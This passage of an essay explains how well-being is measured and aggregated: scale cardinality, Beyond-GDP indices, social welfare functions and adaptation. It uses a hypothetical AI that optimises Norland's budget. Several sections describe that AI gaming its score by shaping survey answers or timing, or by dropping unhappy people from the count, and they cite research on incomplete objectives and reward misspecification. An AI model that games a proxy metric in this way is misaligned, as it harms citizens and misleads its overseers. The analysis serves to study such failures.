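British officials use the WELLBY to inform decisions. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's general manual for appraising public spending, includes it among several ways to value things that have no market price, and says that a ranking by such figures is not enough to make a decision. The monetary value of a WELLBY has not changed. In June 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the Treasury would update its well-being guidance. The Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, referred to the 2021 text and announced no new one, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

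### Whether a seven is always the same seven

Adding up WELLBYs requires two assumptions, which HM Treasury states. The step from 3 to 4 must be worth as much as the step from 7 to 8, and a step must be worth the same for everybody. Economists call a scale with equal steps cardinal. On an ordinal scale, the numbers only rank states, as first, second and third do in a race, so averages depend on which numbers the researcher chose.

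The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang made this old worry precise in *The sad truth about happiness scales* (2019), which showed that researchers can almost never establish which of two groups is happier on average without assuming something about the scale. Suppose 100 people in the north of Norland and 100 in the south say whether they are not too happy, pretty happy or very happy.

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average, scoring 0, 1, 2 | Average, scoring 0, 1, 3 |
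|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20 | 60 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| South | 40 | 25 | 35 | 0.95 | 1.30 |

The north comes out happier with the usual scores of 0, 1 and 2, but the south does if "very happy" is scored 3 instead of 2. The survey answers are the same in both cases, and both sets of scores preserve the order of the answers.

The table still treats everyone who gives the same answer as equally happy. Bond and Lang drop that assumption too. They start from the standard model, in which happiness in each group follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They then stretch the scale by replacing each level of happiness h with eᶜʰ, where a larger c means a stronger stretch. The new average is

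exp(cμ + ½c²σ²)

The spread σ now raises the average, so the stretch favours the more varied group. If that group started behind, it takes the lead once c is greater than 2(μ₁ − μ₂)/(σ₂² − σ₁²). If it started ahead, a stretch in the other direction, which exaggerates differences among the miserable, reverses the order. The order can't be reversed this way only if the two spreads are exactly equal. Fitting bell curves to the table gives the north a mean of 0.50 and a spread of 0.59, and the south a mean of 0.40 and a spread of 1.57, so a c of 0.1 is enough to put the south ahead. That is a gentle stretch, since making happiness in the south as lopsided as incomes in the United States would require a c of about 0.8.

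The south is an easy case because its answers are so spread out. In an online appendix to the paper, Bond and Lang (2018) reversed all nine of the well-known findings they examined, though some needed much more stretching than others. One was the Easterlin paradox, the observation that Americans have become richer over the decades without reporting more happiness. Stretching in the direction that exaggerates misery removes the paradox at a c of about 0.68, but the opposite finding, that happiness rose with income, becomes statistically significant at the usual 5% level only at a c of 2.25.

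They also tested whether different groups use the answers in the same way. This is impossible with only three possible answers, because the data would look the same whether men were happier than women or had a lower standard for calling themselves happy. With four or more answers, they could test it by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve or a stretched version of one. In every case, they rejected the hypothesis that the groups shared a standard.

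### Replies to Bond and Lang

A possible reversal is only a problem if people might really use the scale that way. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) raise this question in the title of their reply, *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that "ordinal or cardinal?" is too narrow a question, and that researchers should ask how close to cardinal the answers are. In the table, the north stays ahead unless the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" is more than a third larger than the step below it. Evidence that the steps are within, say, a fifth of each other would therefore be enough to show that the north is ahead, at least if people who give the same answer are about equally happy.

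The best evidence of this kind comes from what people do after they answer. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, Britain and Australia, with about 700,000 observations over four decades. It compared people's ratings of their jobs, partners, neighbourhoods and health with whether they later quit, separated, moved house or went to hospital. People who gave lower ratings were more likely to take these actions, and the relationship was close to a straight line. For example, people who rated their job satisfaction 6 out of 7 had a 10% probability of quitting, according to Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive*. A single rating also predicted behaviour better than a collection of social and economic facts about the person. In Oxford Sparks'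 *Feelings 'ratings' are highly predictive of future behaviour*, Kaiser cautions that nobody knows whether the result holds in poorer countries.

This makes it very hard to believe that the numbers are meaningless. It is weaker evidence that the steps are equal, because a straight line shows that only if the urge to leave rises evenly with unhappiness. It is even weaker evidence that scores are comparable between people, because the average line could be just as straight if half of all workers rated every job one point better than it felt. Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*, which disputes Bond and Lang's assumptions, separates the condition that people use the scale in equal steps from the condition that a given number means the same from one person to the next.

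So we can put a fair amount of trust in large effects on life satisfaction, such as that of unemployment, but little in small differences between the averages of varied groups. Norland could let its AI adopt a reform only if the score rises under several plausible ways of assigning numbers to the survey answers. The AI would then pass over some good reforms, but it would no longer move money from north to south just because someone in the statistics office scored an answer as 3 rather than 2.

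### A headline number

In February 2026, Burger and colleagues argued for putting people's own assessments of their lives, above all life satisfaction, at the top of national statistics. More than 70% of OECD countries now have a framework that displays well-being as a dashboard of many indicators. Burger and colleagues argue that without a headline figure, the numbers overwhelm readers and politicians quote whichever ones suit them. Life satisfaction reflects everything that matters to the person answering, including things that experts forgot to list. American women report no more happiness than in the 1970s, although the pay gap has narrowed and many other conditions have improved. A dashboard of conditions alone would have shown steady progress. Researchers can also use the headline figure to organise the rest of the dashboard, by estimating how strongly each condition affects life satisfaction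 and weighting it accordingly.

Burger and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in using life satisfaction as a measure. People get used to better conditions, so satisfaction may level off while lives improve, and nobody can score above 10. The average doesn't show how unequally satisfaction is distributed, or whether a country is using up resources that future generations will need. People in bad circumstances may also have lowered their expectations, as Sen argued. Burger and colleagues respond that homeless people do typically report lower satisfaction, which suggests that this adjustment is incomplete.

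Bond and Lang would rather have no headline figure. In an interview with Medical Xpress (2019), Lang recommended tracking suicide, length of life, illness and environmental damage. Bond said that people want one summary score because "it's a really seductive thing", but that it usually leads to worse policy. The two sides disagree less than it sounds, because Burger and colleagues would publish the other indicators too. Their proposal seems right for a newspaper front page, since a reader who sees satisfaction and suicides rising together will at least ask why.

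### Rewarding an AI for the answers

Burger and colleagues want life satisfaction to be "the headline indicator, not the sole policy target", and they use this distinction to answer the objection that people might respond to surveys strategically to influence policy. They know of no evidence that people do this, and say governments could in any case target living conditions instead of survey answers. But Norland's AI does target the answers. If it sends more money to districts whose low scores look easiest to raise, residents who understand this have a reason to report a 4 when they feel like a 6, and to report the 6 after the money arrives.

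The AI can also change people's answers without changing their lives, as in the example of the September payment. Earlier questions, the interviewer and the weather can all affect what people say in a survey. Researchers handle this with large samples and a fixed order of questions, which works because the errors aren't deliberate. An AI that could influence the survey's timing or design would look for the conditions that produce high answers. In its training data, both sunny survey days and better lives go with higher satisfaction, and it is easier to hold a survey on a sunny day than to improve people's lives.

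Other measures have weaknesses too. If the AI maximises feelings over the day, it will favour whatever people are doing on the days they fill in the diary. If it maximises years of schooling, it can keep bored teenagers in class for longer. Equivalent income can rise when neither money nor health improves, although it seems safer because it depends on facts about both. If a campaign persuades Kari that back pain is a minor nuisance, her equivalent income rises from 350,000 to 480,000 crowns, even though her back is no better. These weaknesses matter little in an ordinary survey, where nobody is looking for the easiest way to raise the number.

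In Kaiser and Oswald's data, people who gave higher ratings were less likely to leave, which suggests checking job satisfaction ratings against quitting rates. If Norlanders' reported job satisfaction rises for three years but they keep quitting at the same rate, the AI has probably improved the answers more than the jobs. The statistics office would have to keep the quitting rate out of the score, though, or the AI could raise the score by making it expensive to quit.

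## Combining many dimensions and many citizens into one number

Suppose Norland's statistics office has good figures for income, health, loneliness and clean air. The AI still can't tell from these figures alone which of two budgets is better if one raises incomes but worsens health, or helps the old at the expense of the young. To give each budget a single score, somebody has to decide how much weight each dimension and each person gets, and what to leave out.

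### Thirty-one indicators and no headline number

The United Nations is trying to get governments to agree on a list of dimensions. In May 2025, its Secretary-General appointed a group of experts to propose measures of progress beyond gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026) proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators with four components:

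- Foundational principles (5 indicators): peace, human rights and respect for the planet. Deaths in conflict and greenhouse gas emissions are examples.
- Current well-being (14): household income, healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness and so on.
- Equity and inclusion (6): for example, the richest 1%'s share of wealth.
- Sustainability and resilience (6): what a country has to live on later, including its natural assets and people's trust in one another.

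Close to half of the indicators come from the UN's existing Sustainable Development Goals, so most countries could start using the dashboard quickly.

The experts acknowledge that when one indicator improves and another gets worse, a dashboard can't show whether the country is better off overall. They recommend developing a few headline numbers that could, but they couldn't agree on any and only sketched two options. One is household income per person, raised for countries with less inequality than a fixed reference level and lowered for countries with more. The other, broader option also reduces the figure when health, environmental quality or some other dimension falls short of a benchmark, such as the median. An AI that maximised this broader number would have a reason to raise life expectancy to the benchmark, but not beyond it.

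In *Progressing Beyond GDP*, Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues (2026) suggest a headline number called gross national sustainable development, which combines an improved GDP with an index of living standards. Samans, writing for the World Economic Forum (2026), says governments should report subjective and other non-material well-being separately. A month earlier, Burger and colleagues had proposed making life satisfaction the headline number instead.

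Governments disagree too. The UN's member states began discussing the experts' report in May 2026, with Spain and Guyana leading the talks. In September, after more than 160 submissions, Spain circulated a paper describing a three-way split between those who want no headline number, those who want a few, and those who want a single index. According to the United Nations (2026), the talks resumed on 10 November under Spain and Malaysia, with a roadmap for further consultations followed by negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

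### What the weights do

Suppose Norland scores income and health from 0 to 1 and is considering two policies. Policy A would be very good for incomes and mediocre for health, while policy B would be fairly good for both.

| | Income | Health | Average, equal weights | Average, weight 0.6 on income | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Policy B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

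The policies tie in an ordinary average with equal weights. If income gets a weight of 0.6 and health 0.4, A wins. B wins under the geometric mean, which multiplies the two scores and takes the square root. In the equally weighted average, a point of health is always worth one point of income. In the geometric mean, the relative value of health and income depends on their current scores. Under policy A, health is the lower score, so a small gain in health is worth 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 times as much as an equal gain in income. The geometric mean therefore discourages lopsided results, and it is zero if any dimension scores zero.

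The UN experts distinguish two families of methods for choosing weights. One family, data-driven methods, derives the weights from statistical patterns. Principal component analysis, for example, gives the most weight to indicators that tend to move together. If income, schooling and housing rise and fall together while suicide varies independently, suicide gets little weight, however important it is. The experts object that such methods still contain hidden value judgements.

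Normative methods start from a view about what should count. The simplest gives every dimension the same weight, as the Human Development Index does. The experts call this easy to communicate but "essentially arbitrary". Officials can instead ask a panel or the public, which makes the judgements explicit, though the answers depend on who takes part and how the question is asked. Or researchers can estimate the weights from citizens' own preferences, using their choices, their stated trade-offs, or the relationship between each condition and life satisfaction. This last approach seems best for a government that wants to serve its citizens' values instead of a committee's. It is also the hardest to carry out, and if researchers use life satisfaction, losses that people get used to will receive too little weight.

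Even with equal weights, the trade-off between dimensions depends on how the office scales each one. If it scores life expectancy from 0 at 60 years to 1 at 90, one more year adds 0.033. If it changes the scale to run from 75 to 85, one more year adds 0.1. A year of life then offsets three times as much income as before, although both weights are still 0.5.

### Europe against America

The choice of formula can reverse which of two places appears to have improved more. *A comparison of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing across the Atlantic* (Benczur, Cariboni and colleagues, 2026) compares the European Union with the United States from 2010 to 2023. GDP per person grew by 25% in the United States and 17% in the EU, but an index of current well-being rose by 1.2 percentage points in the United States and 9.5 in the EU. A broader index, which also covers resources for the future, resilience,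 nature, inequality and institutions, fell by 0.5 points in the United States and rose by 4.0 in the EU.

The researchers, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, built the broader index from 42 indicators. They rescaled each indicator so that the worst value in their data became 0 and the best became 1, averaged the indicators within each component, and took the geometric mean of the six components. The choice of indicators also sets weights, because adding a second road safety indicator would roughly double the influence of road safety on its component. Giovannini, Benczur and colleagues describe how the Commission cut an earlier European list from more than 1,000 indicators to 140 and then 50, partly through consultations between departments. They found it hard to go below 50 without losing agreement that the list was comprehensive.

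The evidence looks strong that well-being in the United States has fallen relative to the EU. Americans' average life satisfaction fell from 7.27 to 6.72 while Europeans' rose from 6.43 to 6.58, and suicide rates rose in the United States and fell in the EU. It is less clear whether Americans or Europeans are better off. The United States still leads slightly on life satisfaction and by a wide margin on resources for the future, such as capital and university education, but the EU leads on equivalent income adjusted for life expectancy and inequality.

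Brosio and Giovannini (2026), in *Measuring the Right Things Reveals a Stronger Europe*, use these results to argue against basing European policy on GDP alone. They note that the EU's well-being improved nearly eight times as much as America's. That ratio is less reliable than the finding that the EU improved more, because it divides by a very small number. If different scaling had given the United States a rise of 2.4 points instead of 1.2, the EU's improvement would have been nearly four times as large.

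### Dimensions first, or people first

If Norland averages each dimension across all citizens and then combines the averages, as most national indices do, the result won't show whether the same people suffer several problems at once. Suppose two villages have four residents each. In the first, two residents are both poor and sick, and the other two are neither. In the second, two are poor and the other two are sick. Half the residents are poor and half are sick in both villages, so any index built from these averages gives the villages the same score.

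To see the difference, the office first has to combine the dimensions for each person. Alkire, Evans and Foster (2025) propose a small set of counting measures that do this for acute poverty, moderate poverty and well-being. In a simple version, the office sets a minimum for each dimension, counts how many each person falls below, and classes people as badly off if the count is high enough. The UN experts included a measure of this kind, the multidimensional poverty index, to show overlapping deprivations.

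Counting who meets each minimum requires less precise data than averaging, but an AI could exploit the minimums. If the minimum is ten years of schooling, the AI scores higher by giving one more year to somebody with nine than three more years to somebody with four.

### Adding up citizens

Suppose the office now has one well-being score for each person. In *The Political Economy of AI* (2024), the Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy writes social welfare as a general function of these scores, F(V₁, …, Vₙ), where V₁ is the first person's well-being and so on. Economists and philosophers mostly argue about three versions of F.

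A utilitarian social welfare function adds up everyone's well-being. A prioritarian one gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off, for instance by adding up the logarithms of people's well-being scores. A maximin function ranks outcomes only by the well-being of the worst-off person.

Imagine that Norland has only two citizens, Ingrid and Olav, and must choose between a budget for railways and a budget for clinics.

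| | Ingrid | Olav | Sum | Sum of logarithms | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 9 | 3 | 12 | 3.30 | 3 |
| Clinics | 6 | 5 | 11 | 3.40 | 5 |

A utilitarian AI builds the railways. A prioritarian AI that uses logarithms funds the clinics, and so does a maximin AI.

For small changes, Kasy multiplies each person's gain by a welfare weight ω and adds up the results:

dF = Σ ωᵢ dVᵢ

In the utilitarian sum every ω is 1. With logarithms ω is 1/V, so a small gain for Olav at 3 counts three times as much as the same gain for Ingrid at 9. Under maximin, only the worst-off person has any weight. A common formula connects all three:

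W = Σ Vᵢ^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

When γ is 0, this is the utilitarian sum. As γ approaches 1, it ranks outcomes the same way as the logarithms, and as γ becomes very large, it approaches maximin. The AI switches from railways to clinics when γ passes about 0.64. Few Norlanders will have an opinion on whether γ should be 0.6 or 0.7, even though that choice determines whether the AI builds railways or clinics.

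Utilitarians can fairly reply that their view already favours the poor in most budget decisions, because an extra thousand crowns does more for a poor person than for a rich one. This holds only if the AI adds up well-being. Kasy notes that some models in law and economics add up money instead, so a euro for a billionaire counts as much as a euro for somebody who is starving. But a utilitarian AI that adds up well-being still gives money to whoever benefits most from it, so if Olav has a chronic illness that limits how much he can enjoy anything, it gives the money to Ingrid.

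Maximin avoids that result but leads to worse ones. It ranks an outcome where Ingrid and Olav are both at 3.1 above one where Ingrid is at 9 and Olav is at 3. In a country of five million, the worst-off person may be someone no treatment can help much, and a maximin AI would spend almost any amount to make that person's life very slightly better.

A prioritarian function with a moderate γ seems the most reasonable of these for a national budget, but unlike the other two, it needs a scale with a meaningful zero. Suppose the office adds 5 to every answer, so that its scale runs from 5 to 15 instead of 0 to 10. Railways now give scores of 14 and 8, and clinics give 11 and 10. Adding logarithms ranks outcomes in the same way as multiplying the scores, and 14 × 8 = 112 is more than 11 × 10 = 110. The AI now builds the railways instead of the clinics, though nobody's life has changed. The sum and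 the minimum would rank the budgets as before. Zero could be set at a life no better than being dead, but the British Treasury had little evidence about where on the scale that lies.

### Why rankings aren't enough

Norland might try to avoid comparing people's well-being by asking citizens only to rank the budgets. The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this can't work in general. He considered any society with at least two people and at least three options, and required four things of the rule that turns individual rankings into a social one:

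- It must produce a complete and consistent ranking, whatever rankings people submit.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, the social ranking must agree.
- The social ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two.
- No single person may be a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail.

Arrow's theorem states that no rule meets all four requirements. Majority voting, for example, does not always give a consistent ranking. Suppose Nils ranks schools above roads above parks, Siri ranks roads above parks above schools, and Tor ranks parks above schools above roads. By two votes to one, schools beat roads, roads beat parks, and parks beat schools. Each option loses to another, so an AI that had to pick the majority's favourite could not settle on one.

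Comparing well-being between people offers a way around the problem of combining citizens' rankings, because it adds information that rankings lack. If the statistics office can establish how well each citizen would do under each option, on a common scale, it has that information.

| | Nils | Siri | Tor | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | 8 | 2 | 5 | 15 | 2 |
| Roads | 7 | 7 | 4 | 18 | 4 |
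| Parks | 3 | 6 | 6 | 15 | 3 |

Everybody's ranking is the same as before, but roads now win under both the utilitarian sum and maximin. Knowing how strongly each person feels helps only if everyone's scores are on a common scale, so that Nils's 7 means the same as Siri's 7.

As Kasy points out, people's choices don't reveal how one person's well-being compares with another's. Norland would have to rely on survey answers, even though Bond and Lang's tests suggest that different groups use the answers differently. We do make rough comparisons with confidence, for instance between a person in severe pain and one whose train is late. Such comparisons are therefore good enough to avoid Arrow's theorem when differences in well-being are large, but an AI that computes scores to two decimal places will also act on small differences.

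### Who belongs in the total

Norland has to decide whose well-being counts before adding it up. Kasy asks whether a society consists of everyone with a certain citizenship or everyone living in a certain territory, and why it should exclude people in other countries, future generations or animals. If Norland's AI counts only citizens, a foreign fruit picker who has lived in the country for ten years has a welfare weight of zero. The AI would house her in a damp barracks if that freed up money for citizens.

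The AI could also cheat by changing who is counted. Suppose Norland has 5 million people, of whom 4.9 million have a life satisfaction of 7 and 100,000 have a life satisfaction of 3. The average is 6.92. If the 100,000 are no longer counted, the average rises to 7.00, even though nobody is happier. If unemployment lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points, as the British estimate suggests, the AI would have to find jobs for about 870,000 unemployed people to raise the average by the same amount.

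An AI could do this without revoking anyone's citizenship. Household surveys tend to miss people in prisons, hospitals and hostels, so moving unhappy people into institutions would remove them from the data. Closing the services they depend on might lead some of them to emigrate.

Maximising the total instead of the average would remove this incentive, since losing a person with a score of 3 lowers the total by 3. But a larger population can then raise the total even if everyone is worse off. For example, ten million people at 4 have a higher total than five million at 7. A better solution is to fix the list of people at the start of each period and keep following everyone on it, including those who move abroad or into an institution. The office would also need to assign a score to those who die, or the average would rise whenever someone with a below-average score died.

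Any national list leaves out people in other countries. The UN experts acknowledge that their dashboard mostly measures what happens within a country, and they recommend separate indicators for the country's effects abroad. Without such indicators in its score, Norland's AI would export toxic waste if doing so raised well-being at home.

### What happens to things outside the score

A dimension that the score omits has a weight of zero, just like the fruit picker. The UN experts deliberately left out violations such as torture and forced disappearances. They think these can't meaningfully be reduced to metrics and want legal commitments and institutional safeguards to deal with them instead. That is a good approach for a dashboard that people read, but an AI that maximised the 31 indicators would treat torture as bad only to the extent that it worsened one of them.

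Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete objective leads to disaster. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only J of them (J < L). The person always wants more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so the attributes can't all rise together. The robot keeps changing the world to raise its objective.

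They illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective, because the other two are harder to measure.

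Suppose revenue and engagement both start at 1, and diversity and community well-being both start at 7, so the true value is 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the true value rises to a peak of 20, when all four attributes are at 5. Anyone who evaluated the system at this point would call it a success. But the system continues, because its own score counts only revenue and engagement, and that score is 10 and can still rise. It ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, which brings the true value down to 14.1, lower than at the start.

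The damage in this example is limited because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases where an omitted attribute can fall much further. For any level of true value, however low, a robot that keeps maximising will eventually push the world below that level if at least one omitted attribute has enough room to fall. This holds for every choice of J attributes and every continuous objective that increases with each of them.

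The proof starts with all possible states of the world that are at least as good as the level you named. Under the theorem's conditions, one of these states has the highest robot score. From there, the robot can still increase its score by reducing an omitted attribute further and using the freed resources to raise an included one. The highest scores therefore belong to states worse than the level you named, and the robot ends up in one of them.

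The theorem requires that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. In mathematical terms, the set of acceptable states must be compact. This is true, for example, if each additional unit of an attribute adds less value, relative to the resources it uses, than the one before. If some attribute could grow forever without making anything else much worse, the theorem would not guarantee a bad result.

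Norland fits these conditions only partly. Its budget is fixed, so spending on one dimension competes with spending on another, and returns diminish. But funding for a minority-language school can't fall below zero, and some omitted goods improve along with included ones, as when healthier people see more of their friends. The theorem is still a reason for parliament not to treat a few good years as evidence that the score omits nothing important, though it doesn't show that every incomplete score would ruin Norland.

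Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to make the robot leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. This is difficult because the robot has to avoid affecting things that nobody has listed. The second is to keep updating the objective. At each step, people include the J attributes they currently care about most, relative to the resources needed to increase them, and let the robot work for a short time before choosing again. This guarantees improvement until the attributes competing for a place on the list matter equally, provided that the robot doesn't waste resources, doesn't interfere with the updates, and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. Without the assumption about waste, the only safe choice is to switch the robot off immediately.

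The remedies work best together. If people include only the attributes that currently matter most and least in the objective, and the robot holds everything else constant, repeated updates lead to the best possible state. For Norland, this would mean setting a new objective every year or so. But parliament would have to know what citizens currently care about most, and it wanted a well-being measure partly to find that out.

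Adding dimensions to be safe can also backfire if some of them are only means to well-being. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay at an intermediate goal, which has no value in itself, or move on to the final goal. Reaching the final goal earns a reward of M, but the agent then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the designers mistakenly give the intermediate goal a reward of M/20, the agent earns more reward on average by staying there forever. Household income, which is among the UN's 31 indicators, is mostly a means. If Norland's score gives income some weight of its own as well as counting what people do with it, the AI may keep people earning when they would be better off going home.

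### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" is a real case of an objective that left things out, and the company's own staff later described some of the effects. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, gave the company's account in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018). He wrote that the ranking already used signals such as how many people reacted to, commented on or shared a post, and would now also favour posts that sparked conversations.

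According to internal documents described by KEYT, a Californian television station, Facebook's new metric gave different numbers of points to likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and also considered the relationship between the people involved. It did not distinguish kind comments from furious ones. The change quickly helped with Facebook's engagement problem, according to an internal note from November 2019.

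The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported on other internal documents, in which staff warned that the change was making the platform angrier. Company researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage and sensationalism because such posts attracted the comments and reactions that the algorithm rewarded. A team of data scientists wrote of "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content, such as politics and news". For example, a BuzzFeed article about things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying got tens of thousands of comments and shares, far more than the site's posts about self-care and animals.

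Facebook defended the change and attributed political division to older causes, according to the headline of Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. The company also said it was testing ways to reduce political content.

Columbia Journalism Review's *Journal series reveals concerns inaction at Facebook* says the Journal found that the change did nothing to improve users' well-being. The quoted memos don't quite support that, because they describe what people posted, not whether users became better or worse off. Some users may have gained from seeing more from their friends even as the political part of the feed got worse.

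The memos are better evidence about how omissions do harm. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot alone sacrifices the omitted attributes. At Facebook, publishers learned what earned points and supplied more of it, so people outside the company helped lower the quality of political debate. Norland should expect the same from its hospitals, schools and local councils, which would soon learn which results bring in money.

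### Whether a dashboard avoids the problem

Even if the AI is given the whole dashboard and no total, it needs some rule for cases where indicators conflict so that it can pick one budget from millions. Any such rule implies trade-offs between the indicators.

The most cautious rule is to adopt a budget only if no indicator gets worse. Even if each of the 31 indicators had an independent 90% chance of not getting worse, a budget would pass only about 4% of the time. When no budget passes, Norland keeps last year's, which also contains trade-offs.

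Another rule is to rank the indicators and improve the most important one first. If health comes first, the AI will accept any loss of income for the smallest gain in health. Parliament could also set a floor for each indicator and let the AI maximise one of them, say life satisfaction, as long as none falls below its floor. This prevents the worst results, but the AI will let every other indicator fall to its floor whenever this raises life satisfaction, so the height of the floors matters as much as weights would.

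The dashboard can work if the AI leaves the choice to parliament. The AI could discard every budget that is worse than some alternative on at least one indicator and better on none, then show parliament a varied selection of the rest. Parliament would still be making trade-offs. If the score is a simple weighted average, choosing policy A over policy B implies a weight on income of more than 0.5. Kasy suggests inferring such weights from a society's decisions, as a measure of whose interests have power. Norland's statistics office could publish the weights implied by each budget, and voters who thought income had counted for too much could vote accordingly at the next election.

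## How preferences, survey answers and ideas of a good life change

Norland's voters are mostly the same people from one election to the next, but not over thirty years. In that time some die, others reach voting age, and the rest change jobs, families and sometimes opinions. To interpret the well-being score over such a long period, even if it stays flat, Norlanders need to know whether there has been a change in their lives, in how they feel about their lives, or only in how they answer the survey question.

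### Two sevens

In 2026 Solveig, whose greatest passion is mountain hiking, tells the office that her life satisfaction is 7. Two years later, an accident leaves her unable to walk. When the office asks again in 2036, she still answers 7. Five things can change a well-being score or keep it the same, and each could explain her answer.

| What changed | What may have happened to Solveig |
|---|---|
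| Conditions | Losing the use of her legs made her life worse, but a better job and a happy marriage made up for it. |
| Feelings (adaptation) | She was miserable for two years and then got used to the wheelchair. She would still give almost anything to walk. |
| Preferences | She lost interest in hiking, took up chess, and would no longer give up much to walk again. |
| The scale (scale shift) | She feels worse than in 2026, but by 7 she now means "good for someone with my injury". |
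| Noise | She feels worse and would usually say 5, but the office rang on an unusually good day. |

Several of these can happen at once. One way to keep them apart is to write

answer = g(s) + e

Here s is how satisfied Solveig really is, g is how she turns her satisfaction into a number, and e is noise. New conditions change s, and so do adaptation and new preferences, which alter how satisfied she is with the same conditions. A scale shift changes g but not s. Fabian (2021), in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, calls g the "reporting function" and compares people to two teachers who agree about how good an essay is but give it different grades.

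Adaptation is easy to confuse with a change of preference. If Solveig has adapted, she feels fine but still ranks walking far above not walking, whereas a change of preference would alter that ranking. Suppose an AI is deciding whether to fund a treatment for spinal injuries. If Solveig has adapted, a hedonist AI has little reason to fund it, but a desire-based AI has a strong one. If her preferences have changed, neither has much reason. If she is only using the survey scale differently, both should fund it. Her two survey answers of seven are consistent with all three cases.

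Noise is large for one person. Fabian cites correlations of only 0.5 to 0.7 between answers that the same people gave a day to two weeks apart. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and answers have a standard deviation of 2.1, as in Fabian's Australian survey. The difference between two answers from the same person then has a standard deviation of

2.1 × √(2 × (1 − 0.6)) ≈ 1.9 points

although little in most people's lives changes within two weeks. In an average over 10,000 people the same noise shrinks to about 0.02 points, as long as the errors are independent. A national score can therefore be fairly free of noise even if Solveig's own answers are not. The other four sources of change don't cancel out in this way, because a war, a boom or a new fashion can push millions of people in the same direction.

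### Getting used to things

In a 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues, accident victims rated themselves significantly less happy than other people did, though still above the middle of the scale, and they took no more pleasure than others in ordinary events. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, point out that people often misquote this study, which is the usual source of the claim that accident victims soon become as happy as they were before. Later research, which followed people before and after they became disabled, found that they adapted only partly.

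How far people adapt depends on what has happened to them. The psychologist Richard Lucas and colleagues used surveys that followed thousands of Germans for many years. They found that life satisfaction rose around a wedding and then, on average, gradually returned to its earlier level. People who lost their jobs did not fully recover, even after they found new ones.

These are averages, and individual lives vary much more. Lysberg, Bertelsen and colleagues (2020), in *Change and stability*, used data on more than 14,500 Norwegians who were in their twenties or thirties in the mid-1980s. Over the next 20 years, only about 20% of them kept a stable level of life satisfaction.

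If Norland estimates its weights from life satisfaction, marriage will get a small weight and unemployment a large one. The large weight for unemployment seems right on any theory of well-being. The small weight for marriage is more doubtful, because a couple who no longer feel the thrill of the wedding may still want to stay married more than they want almost anything else. The German results also come from the same people answering the same question each year, so newlyweds who are still just as satisfied but have started rating their lives more strictly would look as if they had adapted.

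### When a number changes its meaning

Fabian retells a case in which researchers asked a man in the early stages of chemotherapy whether his condition limited him in his hobbies. He said that his hobby, gardening, had become very difficult, and chose "quite a bit". Four weeks later he could no longer garden at all and was reading instead, but this time he chose "a little". His two answers alone don't show whether he had discovered that he liked reading nearly as much, which would be a real gain, or had lowered his idea of what a hobby was.

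Fabian surveyed 278 master's students and 1,050 other Australians to look for scale shift. Everyone drew a line showing how their life satisfaction had changed over the past ten years, rated their satisfaction today from 1 to 10, and said what rating they would have given ten years ago. For 180 people, or 13.6%, the line and the ratings didn't match. Of these, 82 drew a large change but gave ratings at most one point apart, and the other 98 gave ratings that moved in the opposite direction from their line. Bad memory can't easily explain the mismatch, since the line and the old rating both depend on memories of the same period. Carelessness could explain some of it, although Fabian thinks too many people gave reversed answers for that to be the main reason. Fabian also didn't ask what people meant by each number, so the survey can't prove that the meaning had changed.

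The drawings also raise doubts about adaptation. Of 640 people who drew large ups and downs, only 75 ended close to where they had started and gave the same rating for both dates. Yearly surveys suggest more adaptation, and scale shift could explain part of the difference.

Prati and Senik apply the same idea to whole countries. They start from the Easterlin paradox, the flat trend in reported satisfaction as countries grow richer. One explanation is that people's wants grow as fast as their incomes, so they become no more satisfied, which is called the "hedonic treadmill". The other is that people do become more satisfied but rate their lives more strictly, because they now know of better possible lives.

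Their method is to ask people today how satisfied they were at some earlier date. The remembered rating and today's rating then use the same scale, so the difference between them measures real change. If the whole scale has moved up or down without stretching, then

satisfaction now, on the old scale = old answer + (answer now − remembered answer)

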